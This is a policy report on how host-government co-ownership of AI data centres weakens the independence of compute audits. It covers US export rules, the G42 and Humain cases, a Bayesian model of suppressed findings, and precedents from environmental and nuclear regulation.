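# Auditor independence when the host government co-owns the audited AI computing facility

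## What an independent audit of an AI computing facility requires

A compute audit is an outside check of what chips an AI computing facility holds, where they are, who uses them and for what. "Compute" means the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, and the data centres that house them. Chip suppliers, export-control offices and other governments have reasons to want such audits. They also need to trust the auditor, which becomes difficult when the host country's government owns part of the facility.

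Suppose a sovereign fund, the vehicle through which a government invests public money, owns 40 per cent of a data centre on that government's territory. A local company runs the data centre and bought 20,000 AI chips for it from a foreign manufacturer. The manufacturer's home country bars it from equipping data centres that serve a certain customer. The manufacturer hears that this customer may be renting time on the chips through a reseller, and asks for proof that it is not. The operating company can produce a customer list, but it hopes to buy more chips and so has a reason to leave the customer off. An outside auditor could check the list against the machines, but would need a visa from the government, a pass to a building that the government partly owns, and someone to pay the fee, quite possibly the data centre itself.

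The case is hypothetical, but most of its elements now appear in US export law. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule in force since 19 November 2026. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. The rule aims to stop companies from getting round the limits on chip shipments by renting chips remotely in third countries, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls.

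Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, set out the official guidance for suppliers in a letter to the chipmaker Nvidia (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). If a supplier ships despite a warning sign it cannot explain, regulators may treat it as having known about the problem, and deliberately avoiding the facts can count against it further. Warren also asked whether Nvidia's board had used external auditors to examine its export compliance. The manufacturer in the case therefore wants a report that can resolve a warning sign, and a report from an auditor whom nobody outside the host country trusts is unlikely to do that.

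### The parties

The case involves five parties. Co-ownership means that the host state holds a share in a facility or its operator, either directly or through a sovereign fund or state-owned company. This share changes what several of the parties stand to gain or lose.

| Party | Role | At a privately owned facility | At a facility the host state co-owns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host state | Governs the territory where the facility stands | Regulates the facility from outside | Regulates a facility in which it has money |
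| Owner | Holds the shares and takes the profit | Private investors | The government, usually beside private investors |
| Operator | Runs the facility day to day | Answers to private owners | Answers partly to the government |
| Auditor | Inspects and reports | Needs the operator's cooperation | Needs the cooperation of an operator and a government with a shared interest |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The supplier, an export-control office, another state or the public | The same, and sometimes the host government too |

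At a private facility, the host state's regulators have little to lose by contradicting the operator. In the case above, a finding that halted chip deliveries would hurt the same government that controls the auditor's entry. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) describes a Prover, which tries to show that it is keeping an agreement, and a Verifier, which examines the evidence. Co-ownership moves the regulator closer to the Prover's side, so the Verifier loses a possible second opinion.

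Different parties may own the building, guard it, own the chips, secure the computer systems and use the computing power, as the Bureau of Industry and Security recognised in guidance on a chip-export rule that has since been rescinded. A sovereign fund that owns the building but none of the chips may have little say over customers, but it still has a say over who can enter the building.

### What an auditor could check

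Compute is practical to inspect because chips are physical objects. Harack and colleagues argue that this makes them easier to put under verifiable controls than data and algorithms. Large-scale AI work also needs thousands of chips for months at a time, and those chips come from a narrow supply chain.

Answering the manufacturer's question requires proving a negative. Clean records on one customer are not enough if nobody knows what a third of the machines were doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction. Inspectors must confirm that the declared uses of the chips are what the operator claims and rule out undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones.

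An audit would naturally start by counting the facility's chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, proposes in the *Summary* of its longer technical paper that international inspectors visit data centres, count the chips, examine them for tampering and set up cameras. It thinks all of this is possible almost immediately. Chips could also confirm their location remotely by exchanging signals with several servers that time the replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a round trip of one millisecond puts the chip within 150 kilometres of the server. But each chip identifies itself with a secret key, which a well-resourced attacker could extract and use to answer from another machine.

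Epoch AI, a research group, cites press reports suggesting that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company under US investigation, has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported. Inspectors with the import records and access to the halls could confirm or refute such a report by counting the chips.

Users are harder to identify than chips, because the legal test extends to a customer's parent company. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that exporters need a licence to supply a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company is located elsewhere. The parent can be hard to identify. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, described Megaspeed as having a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. An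 auditor would probably begin with the operator's files, since *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) notes that computing providers already hold billing information and basic data on how customers use the hardware. Tracing the owners behind a reseller's invoice is closer to financial investigation than to engineering.

A small number of chips may be enough to trigger the November rule, which applies once the restricted group has access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip capability, at one data centre or across several linked ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule on sales to China, covers chips such as Nvidia's H200 that score below 21,000 units each. About 570 chips at that ceiling, or 3 per cent of the 20,000 in the case, would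 reach the threshold. An auditor who sampled a few racks could easily miss them.

The size of a training run, the long computation that produces a model, can be calculated from the number of chips used, the operations each can perform per second, the share of that speed they achieved, and how long they ran. Ten thousand chips capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. If the operator's declared jobs add up to only 2 × 10²⁵, the operator needs to explain the remaining third. The operator might say that the chips ran inefficiently, which is hard to refute, since estimating achievable efficiency is among the open research problems that Baker and colleagues list.

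Heim and colleagues think providers can probably use data they already have to tell large-scale training from other work. To confirm which training data a customer used, or whether it ran a particular safety test, an auditor would need access to the customer's code and data. Checking for barred customers requires less access, which should make it easier for a host to accept. The auditor would still need to look beyond one building, because developers may spread a training run over several smaller sites.

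Cameras, seals and power meters supply much of the evidence for an audit, but the auditor cannot rely on their readings if the host can alter them. The auditor therefore has to test these devices as well as the chips.

An auditor today could count the chips and trace the paying customers with fair confidence, but would have to accept more of the usage logs without verifying them. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They consider the layers that rely on people the most readily available, and expect determined states to be able to circumvent the technical ones until research advances. Harack and colleagues judge that compliance with rules on data-centre computations cannot be verified today, but could be after five years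 of serious effort.

### Independence, competence and access

Professional codes for accountants distinguish independence of mind from independence in appearance. Auditors are independent in mind when they reach conclusions without influences compromising their judgement, and independent in appearance when a reasonable and informed outsider who knew their ties would see no reason to doubt them. An honest engineer whose brother works for the sovereign fund may be independent in mind but not in appearance. An engineer with no visible ties may appear independent even though strong hopes of a government contract next year compromise their judgement.

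Relying parties cannot directly observe whether an engineer is impartial, so their rules mostly restrict the engineer's ties. The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, for example, requires an outside laboratory to confirm the performance of each shipment before export. The Bureau of Industry and Security forbids the laboratory to hold any ownership or financial stake in the exporter, the recipient or any other party to the sale, or to benefit from the export beyond its testing fee. The laboratory must also have the expertise to verify the chips' specifications. Applied to this case, these terms would exclude an audit firm in which the sovereign fund held shares. They would probably admit a firm that earned half its income from unrelated contracts with the same government, even though that firm would have a strong incentive to be lenient.

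The laboratory works in the United States on samples it picks itself, and nobody in the buyer's country can keep it out. The auditor of a working data centre has no such advantage. Access is a separate requirement from independence and competence, because even an independent and competent auditor cannot vouch for the contents of a hall they have never seen. It means having the right and the practical ability to enter, measure and ask questions.

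Pressure can also come from the party relying on the audit. The Bureau may revoke a laboratory's qualification "at any time and for any reason", which gives the laboratory some reason to avoid displeasing it. A government that wants to embarrass a rival might reward an auditor for finding a violation, and one that wants to sell chips might prefer a clean report. Independence in a compute audit therefore means that the auditor is free to investigate, reach conclusions and report them without reward or punishment from the audited party or its rivals.

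### What exists today

Conditions in export licences are the closest thing to a system of compute audits. In November 2025, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced approval for G42, a state-backed Emirati AI company, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reported that both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and that US officials would monitor compliance. Outsiders could not easily tell what the requirements were, and two months later the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) still called for their publication.

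Conditions of this kind last only as long as the licence requirement behind them. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that in July 2026 the United States allowed the UAE government, G42 and another Emirati firm, Core42, to receive advanced chips without a licence. The permission lapses on 6 April 2027 unless the companies become American before then. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) objected that removing the licences also removed the limits they had imposed on Chinese remote access to Emirati data centres. The November rule appears to restore part of that protection, since it applies worldwide and, on Covington's reading, the July exemption left controls on end use in place. But the duty falls on whoever exports or transfers the chips. The rule gives these suppliers a stronger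 reason to want an audit but does not specify who would carry it out.

US officials sometimes inspect companies abroad with help from local authorities. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) disclosed that US agents, together with Singaporean law enforcement, inspected Megaspeed on site in June 2025 and interviewed its chief executive. Such help is less dependable when the suspected company matters to the host government. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that a key company behind Thailand's national AI effort is suspected of helping to smuggle servers to China. If the allegation is sound, an inspector would be asking the Thai authorities for help with an investigation that would discredit part of their own programme.

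Some AI developers have also agreed to admit outside assessors, but those agreements bind individual companies and give nobody a right to enter a host state's data centre.

International inspection of AI computing facilities has been proposed, but no international inspectorate exists as of December 2026. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examined 24 tools that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, uses to evaluate states' nuclear programmes, and asked which could carry over to AI. Krawec rated itemised hardware inventories for data centres, the counterpart of the lists that states submit of their nuclear material, as low in feasibility because they presuppose a central body with the power to demand them.

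### Five channels of influence

The manufacturer must arrange an audit by contract or ask its own government to negotiate one. Either way, a host state that co-owns the data centre can influence the result through who pays and appoints the auditors, what access and evidence they get, and how they report their findings.

Payment includes future fees as well as the current one, so an auditor paid by the data centre may lose the client if it finds a barred customer. Appointment covers the power to select, reject and replace auditors. A government could influence the audit by rejecting every candidate known to be strict, without putting any pressure on the one it accepts.

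Once the auditor has the job, the host can restrict access by issuing a visa three weeks late or a pass to only two of three halls. Even with full access, the host can control the evidence, because the auditor may depend on customer records that the operator wrote and on meters that a state electricity company maintains. Finally, the host can control reporting. The auditor may identify the reseller and then discover that the sovereign fund has a contractual right to approve the text before the manufacturer reads it. Suppression occurs when an auditor finds a violation but does not report it, or reports it in weakened form. The underlying cause may be the auditor's worry about fees or reappointment.

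A host government that loses one way of influencing the audit can use another. For example, if the manufacturer insists on choosing and paying the auditor, the operator can still decide which logs to hand over.

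## How states come to own or fund AI computing facilities

A host government's power over an audit, and its reasons to fear one, depend on the kind of interest it holds in the facility. Governments now hold many such interests. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists 185 projects in which countries seek their own AI capacity, and 59 per cent of them are infrastructure such as data centres and supercomputers.

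### Six forms of state interest

A government can own a facility outright, invest in it through a sovereign fund, or take a small stake that may carry no votes. It can also hold a golden share, which has trivial value but lets its holder veto certain decisions, such as a sale to foreigners. A government can also fund a facility without owning any of it, by paying a subsidy or promising to buy computing time. The powers below are typical, though a company's articles or a grant's terms can change any of them.

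| Form | What the state can order | What it can learn | What it could lose from a bad audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ownership | Almost anything, including whom to admit and whom to serve | Everything in the operator's files | The fall in the facility's value, and its own good name |
| Sovereign-fund stake | Whatever its votes and board seats allow | Accounts and board papers | Its share of the fall in value |
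| Minority or non-voting stake | Little or nothing | What other shareholders learn | Its share of the fall in value, usually small |
| Golden share | A halt to the decisions it may veto | Advance notice of those decisions | Very little money |
| Subsidy | Compliance with the grant's conditions | Spending and progress reports | Promised jobs and capacity, and political credit |
| Guaranteed purchase | Delivery of the agreed service | Its own usage and bills | Computing that its agencies rely on |

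A state's financial risk is not proportional to its control over the facility. Suppose an auditor finds a barred customer at a $2 billion data centre, and chip deliveries then stop, halving the site's value. A government that owns the whole site loses $1 billion, a fund with 40 per cent loses $400 million, and a shareholder with 5 per cent loses $50 million. The holder of a golden share loses almost nothing, even if its veto gives it more control over the operator than the 5 per cent shareholder has. A government that paid a grant has already spent the money, although the minister who announced it may care a good deal about bad publicity.

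A host state can also have more at stake than its shareholding suggests. If chip supplies depend on a foreign government's permission, a violation at one data centre could stop supplies to all the others in the country, including those in which the state has invested nothing.

### G42 and the United Arab Emirates

The best-documented case is G42, the Emirati AI company, which combines several of these forms. Its investors include Mubadala (Abu Dhabi's $385 billion sovereign fund), Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Just Security calls G42 "state-run". Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. His government office plausibly gives him a say over which foreign inspectors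 enter the country, which a list of shareholders would not show.

G42 has accepted American oversight in stages. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion and took a board seat, after G42 had removed equipment made by China's Huawei and moved work to Microsoft's cloud. TNW reports that the deal gave Microsoft the right to audit G42's use of the technology. Microsoft could therefore audit a company it partly owned. The US rule of January 2026 on chip sales to China bars testing laboratories from having this kind of tie.

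In May 2025 the UAE and US governments unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 leads the consortium, which includes American partners, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). In November, G42 received approval for up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. The Middle East Institute estimates that one gigawatt requires roughly 500,000 chips, so a full campus would hold about 2.5 million, some 70 times the approved number. According to Just Security, G42 had earlier sought 100,000 chips a year, and only a first batch of undisclosed size had reached it by July 2026.

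G42 built the system meant to show its own compliance, a controlled setting for American technology that it calls the Regulated Technology Environment. Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reports that the US State Department described the system as "already operational" after the US and UAE governments met in March 2026. A month earlier, Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, told a congressional hearing that G42 had also agreed to build a "common operating picture", which American officials would use to confirm that nobody was using G42's computing clusters in breach of export rules. After the March meeting, the State Department said only that G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the idea.

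American officials could learn more from a live feed than from an annual visit. But the company under scrutiny supplies the readings, from buildings on its own government's territory. If the feed left out a cluster, the officials would not be able to tell unless someone had first counted the machines.

### The July 2026 export rule

On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department removed the licence requirement for advanced AI chips for certain recipients in the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out three categories:

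- UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces
- G42 and Core42
- eight American companies, among them Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, together with their subsidiaries

Other companies in the UAE still need a licence. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues at Skadden, 2026) advises exporters to check that the final recipient and every end user are on the approved list, because a listed company cannot take delivery for an unlisted user.

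The approval for government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations or the agencies' contractors and grantees. A ministry can obtain chips for its own data centre without a licence, but a company it wholly owns needs one unless the United States lists that company separately, as Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* explains. G42 and Core42 qualify only because the rule names them. The Department also "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs MGX, and its main backers are Mubadala and G42, according to the Business Recorder, a Pakistani newspaper.

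This makes auditing harder where the state owns a facility most directly. There is no longer a chip licence that could carry inspection conditions, although controls on end use still apply. A defence ministry is also among the owners least likely to let a foreign engineer into its data centre.

G42 and Core42 have until 6 April 2027 to become US companies, but a company that misses the deadline can apply to stay on the list. (Egan and colleagues give the date as 10 April, but the official text gives 6 April.) The Commerce Secretary, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, has 30 days to decide on an application. The rule doesn't specify a shareholding at which an Emirati company becomes American.

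The Commerce Department defended the change by citing Emirati support during the US military campaign against Iran, more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, and an export-control system that it considers a regional leader. The department also keeps an export control officer in the UAE and works with local authorities to stop smuggling. In January, the Middle East Institute had argued for chip sales to the Gulf on strategic grounds, saying that the United States needs more computing power abroad to stay ahead of China and that Gulf data centres with American hardware would remain tied to American technology. Core42, which gains directly from the rule, says it will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

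Just Security argues that the United States gave up its means of checking. G42 can now buy millions of chips without the security conditions on earlier shipments. American officials will also have less visibility and legal authority for protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, from theft. The UAE appears to have made no new security commitments in return. The Department estimates that it will receive about 50 fewer licence applications a year across all the goods that the rule covers, and so will have fewer occasions to ask questions.

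Critics also object to financial ties between the two countries' leaders. A company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency venture of the Trump family, months before the first chip approvals. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) reports that MGX used the venture's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and that Senator Warren wants the Commerce Secretary to testify about the rule. Helberg has rejected the suggestion of a favour, saying that the United States wants to export AI chips anyway. TNW notes that nobody has made a finding of improper conduct.

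The loss of conditions is the more serious objection for auditing, even after the November rule on remote access, because it holds regardless of anyone's motives. The financial ties matter mainly for appearances. A third country that relied on American officials to read an audit of G42 might reasonably wonder how carefully they would examine it.

In September 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that G42's executives had held early talks about selling a majority stake to US companies. They were also considering setting up a new company in the United States. G42 declined to comment and had made no final decision. Either step would bring the company further under US law, but the data centres would stay in Abu Dhabi, and Mubadala could well remain a shareholder.

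### The United States as a shareholder

The US government, which would rely on many of these audits, has also become a shareholder in the chipmaker Intel. It in effect converted a grant under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 into a 9.9 per cent stake worth $8.9 billion. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) explains in *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* that the government has no board seat and has agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. The stake is therefore close to non-voting in practice. CSIS still sees a potential conflict of interest, because the government also sets export controls for the whole chip industry.

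Two other chip companies, Nvidia and AMD, pay the government part of their revenue from chip sales to China in exchange for permission to sell certain chips there. The government owns no shares in either company, but it earns money from sales that its own export-control office allows.

Stakes in AI developers would bring the government closer to the data centres themselves. In June 2026 President Trump said he would soon meet technology companies to discuss a partnership, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*. Axios calculates that a 2 per cent stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and notes that the government would then have a financial incentive to help such companies grow. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that leading AI companies pay a one-time tax of 50 per cent in stock, which would go into a public wealth fund. David Sacks,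 a White House adviser, has cautioned against government stakes, partly because a later Democratic administration would inherit them.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that leading AI companies each give 5 per cent of their equity to the US government, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). A source told Reuters that the White House and Anthropic had not discussed a stake (PYMNTS, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*, 2026). In early July 2026 Altman's idea was still only a proposal.

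At these prices, even a small stake would expose a government to large losses. If a damaging audit cut the value of a $1 trillion developer by a tenth, a government with a 5 per cent stake would lose $5 billion. With such a stake, the United States would be host, regulator and part-owner at once, a combination its officials now have to worry about in Abu Dhabi.

### Saudi Arabia, Europe and China

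Saudi Arabia's state interest is easier to trace than the UAE's. Humain, launched in May 2025, belongs to the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign fund, and the oil company Aramco holds a minority stake. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Humain has eleven data centres of 200 megawatts each under construction. According to Just Security, some government services reportedly run on Humain's new chips, so a halt in chip deliveries would hurt the state as both owner and customer. The July rule did not cover Saudi Arabia, so Humain still depends on US licences and their conditions. Just Security expects the kingdom to seek the same treatment as the UAE.

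European governments are preparing two joint subsidy programmes, one for AI and one for computing infrastructure. Both come under Important Projects of Common European Interest, a scheme that lets EU members fund shared projects. SiliconANGLE expects them to begin by early 2027 with at least 17 member states. Joint funding could help auditors, since a government that helped pay for a data centre in a neighbouring country may want a stricter inspection than the host does. Emirati state money has also reached Europe through MGX, which has invested in a Paris data centre built around the French AI company Mistral. An auditor there might have to consider Emirati interests as well as French ones.

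In China the state usually holds a minority of the shares in private AI companies. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*, studied corporate constitutions, procurement contracts and policy documents, with case studies of companies such as Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Tencent. They found that the state influences strategic decisions through board seats and preferred shares, while private managers, often the founders, run the business day to day. Local governments also use subsidies and tax breaks to steer companies towards national goals. An auditor who looked only for state majorities would miss most of this influence. Cheng and Lim acknowledge that some channels of influence do not appear in public documents, and they studied AI companies in general, only some of which run large data centres.

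### The operator's nationality

When a foreign company runs a facility, that company's home government has some authority over it, as well as the host state. To estimate how common this is, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, searched for data-centre projects in 193 countries. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about each country, then reviewed its sources by hand, including news articles, government announcements and industry reports. The search ended in the third quarter of 2024 and found 775 existing and planned projects, worth about $360 billion, in 123 countries outside the United States. Few projects have public chip counts, so the researchers used investment value as a rough measure of computing capacity.

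| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value |
|---|---|---|
| US companies | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese companies | 8% | 5% |
| Domestic companies outside China | 10% | 11% |
| Other foreign companies | 12% | Negligible |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% |

American companies run relatively few of the projects, but these include many of the most expensive ones. Their share of the value rises from 48 per cent to 56 per cent among projects with reported AI uses. The largest uncertainty is the 36 per cent of value for which Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator. The American share would be 75 per cent if those projects were excluded, and would stay at 48 per cent if all their operators turned out to be local companies. The data also predate the 2025 plans for the Abu Dhabi campus and for Humain, and China in particular tends to underreport its projects. The 48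 per cent is therefore a rough estimate for projects announced between 2020 and 2024.

International law gives a state authority over conduct on its territory, which is the basis of the host's power. It also recognises a state's authority over its nationals abroad, including companies. The United States and China have both passed laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. A local company ran the 20,000-chip data centre in the earlier example. If an American cloud provider had run it, US officials could have ordered the provider's head office to produce the customer records without sending anyone to the building, which the sovereign fund partly owned.

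The host government might forbid the transfer, and the provider would then have to disobey one government or the other. Richardson and colleagues caution that a legal claim gives a state control only where it can enforce the claim, and that much depends on the company's cooperation and existing agreements between the countries. American ownership of G42 would give the United States a stronger claim to G42's records. But an inspector would still need Emirati permission to enter the hall and compare those records with the machines.

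## How ownership affects a state's supervision of its own facilities

The argument against relying on audits of data centres that the host state co-owns has three steps:

1. Ownership gives the state something to lose when an auditor reports a violation.
2. The state has ways to influence the auditor.
3. Relying parties know this, so they discount clean reports.

An unfavourable audit can cost a host government money even if it owns no shares in the facility. Suppose a data centre makes a profit of $100 million a year, the government taxes profits at 20 per cent, and an unfavourable audit halves the profit. The government loses $10 million a year in tax. If it also owns shares, it loses part of the after-tax profit, which comes to a further $16 million for a 40 per cent stake or $2 million for a 5 per cent stake. Every host state therefore has some reason to prefer a clean report, and a large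 stake strengthens that reason considerably. A government that owns shares may lose even more if it hides a violation that foreign investigators later expose, but this risk deters it only if it expects the investigators to succeed.

Most of the ways a state can influence an auditor do not depend on ownership. Any host government can refuse a visa, for example. Owning shares adds influence inside the facility, where the operator's managers decide which records and halls the auditor sees. The best evidence on whether governments use this influence comes from environmental regulation and nuclear safety. How much to discount a clean report can be calculated.

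### What a clean report is worth

Let *p* be the probability that a facility is in violation before anyone audits it. Let *d* be the detection rate, the share of violations that the auditor finds, and *s* the suppression rate, the share of those findings that the auditor leaves out or waters down. Assume that the auditor never raises a false alarm. The auditor then reports a violation with probability d(1 − s), so a facility in violation still gets a clean report with probability 1 − d(1 − s). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a facility with a clean report is in violation:

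P(violation | clean report) = p(1 − d(1 − s)) / [p(1 − d(1 − s)) + (1 − p)]

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 facilities are in violation (p = 0.2) and that auditors find 90 per cent of violations (d = 0.9). They find 180 and miss 20. If they report everything they find, 820 facilities get clean reports, and 20 of those, or 2.4 per cent, are in violation. If they suppress half their findings, another 90 violators get clean reports, and 110 of the 910 clean reports, or 12.1 per cent, are wrong. If they suppress 90 per cent of their findings, 182 of the 982 clean reports, or 18.5 per cent, are wrong. Without an audit, a relying party would assume a 20 per cent chance that any given facility is in violation.

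Better instruments raise the detection rate, but they help only with findings that the auditor reports. The table shows the chance of a violation after a clean report, with p fixed at 0.2.

| Detection rate | No suppression | Half suppressed | 90% suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 19.2% |
| 90% | 2.4% | 12.1% | 18.5% |
| 100% | 0% | 11.1% | 18.4% |

An auditor who finds half of all violations and reports every one is as useful as one who finds them all and reports half. Suppose a chip supplier will ship only if the chance of a violation is below 5 per cent. If instruments detect 90 per cent of violations, the supplier can tolerate about 12 per cent of detected violations going unreported. With perfect instruments, it can tolerate 21 per cent. Instruments are more useful if their readings go straight to the relying party, because the auditor and the host then have less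 opportunity to withhold them.

A second audit may not help much. If the host government blocks the same half of all findings each time, a second auditor with the same instruments lowers the chance of a violation only from 12.1 to 11.2 per cent. If the second auditor's findings are blocked independently of the first's, the chance falls to 7 per cent. Two auditors with different ties therefore reduce the risk more than two who answer to the same ministry.

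Relying parties rarely know the suppression rate, but they can discount a clean report without proof of suppression. Suppose an export-control office thinks an auditor is equally likely to report everything or nothing. It should then use the average suppression rate of 0.5 and assume a 12.1 per cent chance of a violation despite a clean report. The same discount applies to an honest auditor's clean report, so the appearance of a conflict also harms a host state that has no violations to conceal.

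Suppression can also increase the number of violations by lowering the chance of exposure. In this example, an operator has a 90 per cent chance of exposure with an honest auditor, but only a 9 per cent chance if the auditor suppresses nine findings in ten. The formula omits this effect because it holds *p* fixed. Nobody has measured suppression in compute audits, so the numbers illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates of any country's record. An auditor who wanted to please a rival state might also raise false alarms, and relying parties would then have to discount adverse reports as well.

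### Public and private facilities under US environmental law

American environmental regulators apply the same rules to public and private facilities that do much the same work. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares the two to test the prediction that public owners break the rules more often and face milder penalties. A private utility can usually pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, whereas a public manager has to win political support for higher charges. Regulators may hesitate to punish a public body because they depend on its services, see its managers as fellow public servants, or expect politicians to overturn the penalty. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power producer, lost several court rulings over a dam that conflicted with environmental law, then won an exemption from Congress.

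The clean-air data covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. The drinking-water data covered 4,277 utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11 per cent of the power plants, 18 per cent of the hospitals and 89 per cent of the water utilities. Konisky and Teodoro used statistical models to account for factors such as a facility's size or water source, its past violations, local poverty, and the state and year.

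| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Any clean-air violation | 9% more likely | Yes |
| High-priority clean-air violation | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Drinking-water health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Drinking-water monitoring violations | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction after a clean-air violation | 1% less likely | No |
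| Fine after a clean-air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a drinking-water violation | 3% less likely | No |

The differences in clean-air violations are small in absolute terms, about one percentage point each, because most facilities comply in most years. The largest gap is in monitoring violations, which include failing to take water samples on time or to report the results. Konisky and Teodoro consider these a better sign of an owner's influence than health violations, which can result from a polluted river. Monitoring violations also matter more for audits, because audits depend on the operator's records.

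When Konisky and Teodoro looked beyond these industries to every type of facility with federally reportable emissions, public facilities still had more clean-air violations, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Public and private facilities may also differ in ways the models did not control for. For example, a public hospital that has to take every patient may have less money for pollution controls.

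The study measures leniency towards violations that regulators had already recorded. Those violations appeared in federal databases whether or not anyone paid a fine, so the 20 per cent gap in fines does not estimate how often violations are suppressed. A government audit in 2011 found that US states underreport drinking-water violations to the federal regulator. Konisky and Teodoro think any bias in this underreporting would probably favour public utilities, which would make the true gap wider.

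Most of the public facilities in the study belonged to local governments, while federal and state agencies enforced the rules. In a co-owned data centre, the same national government may be both owner and regulator, which gives it more reason to be lenient. But a profitable data centre can pay for compliance without asking voters for money. The leniency found in the study is therefore more likely to carry over to data centres than the higher rate of violations is.

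If both effects of state ownership, more violations and suppressed findings, carried over to AI computing facilities, they would compound. For example, if the chance of a violation before the audit rose by a fifth, from 20 to 24 per cent, and half the findings were suppressed, the chance of a violation after a clean report would be 14.8 per cent.

### The break-up of the US Atomic Energy Commission

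Governments have tried to reduce this conflict by giving promotion and supervision to different agencies. The US Atomic Energy Commission originally had both jobs. A 1954 law required it to continue making nuclear weapons, encourage a private nuclear industry and protect the public from that industry's hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* (Walker, 2000) described these functions as "in many respects inseparable and incompatible".

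In 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison asked the Atomic Energy Commission for permission to build an advanced type of reactor within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. A panel of outside experts told the Commission that it had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. According to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over safety regulation, the Atomic Energy Commission refused to give Michigan's governor a copy of the panel's report. It offered one to the congressional committee that oversaw its work, but only if the committee kept it confidential. It then approved construction by three votes to one. Congress had learned of the panel's doubts from Thomas Murray, the commissioner who voted against construction.

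In 1957 Congress ordered the publication of the panel's reports on licence applications, but the Commission continued to withhold other findings. In late 1970 and early 1971 its researchers tested emergency cooling on a small model of a reactor core, and about 90 per cent of the emergency water escaped through the break that had caused the leak. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result was inconclusive. The Commission still tried to keep the result from the public, and even from its oversight committee, while it drafted new cooling requirements. Utilities were pressing for faster licences at the time, and the Commission's chairman was seeking President Nixon's support for a new reactor programme.

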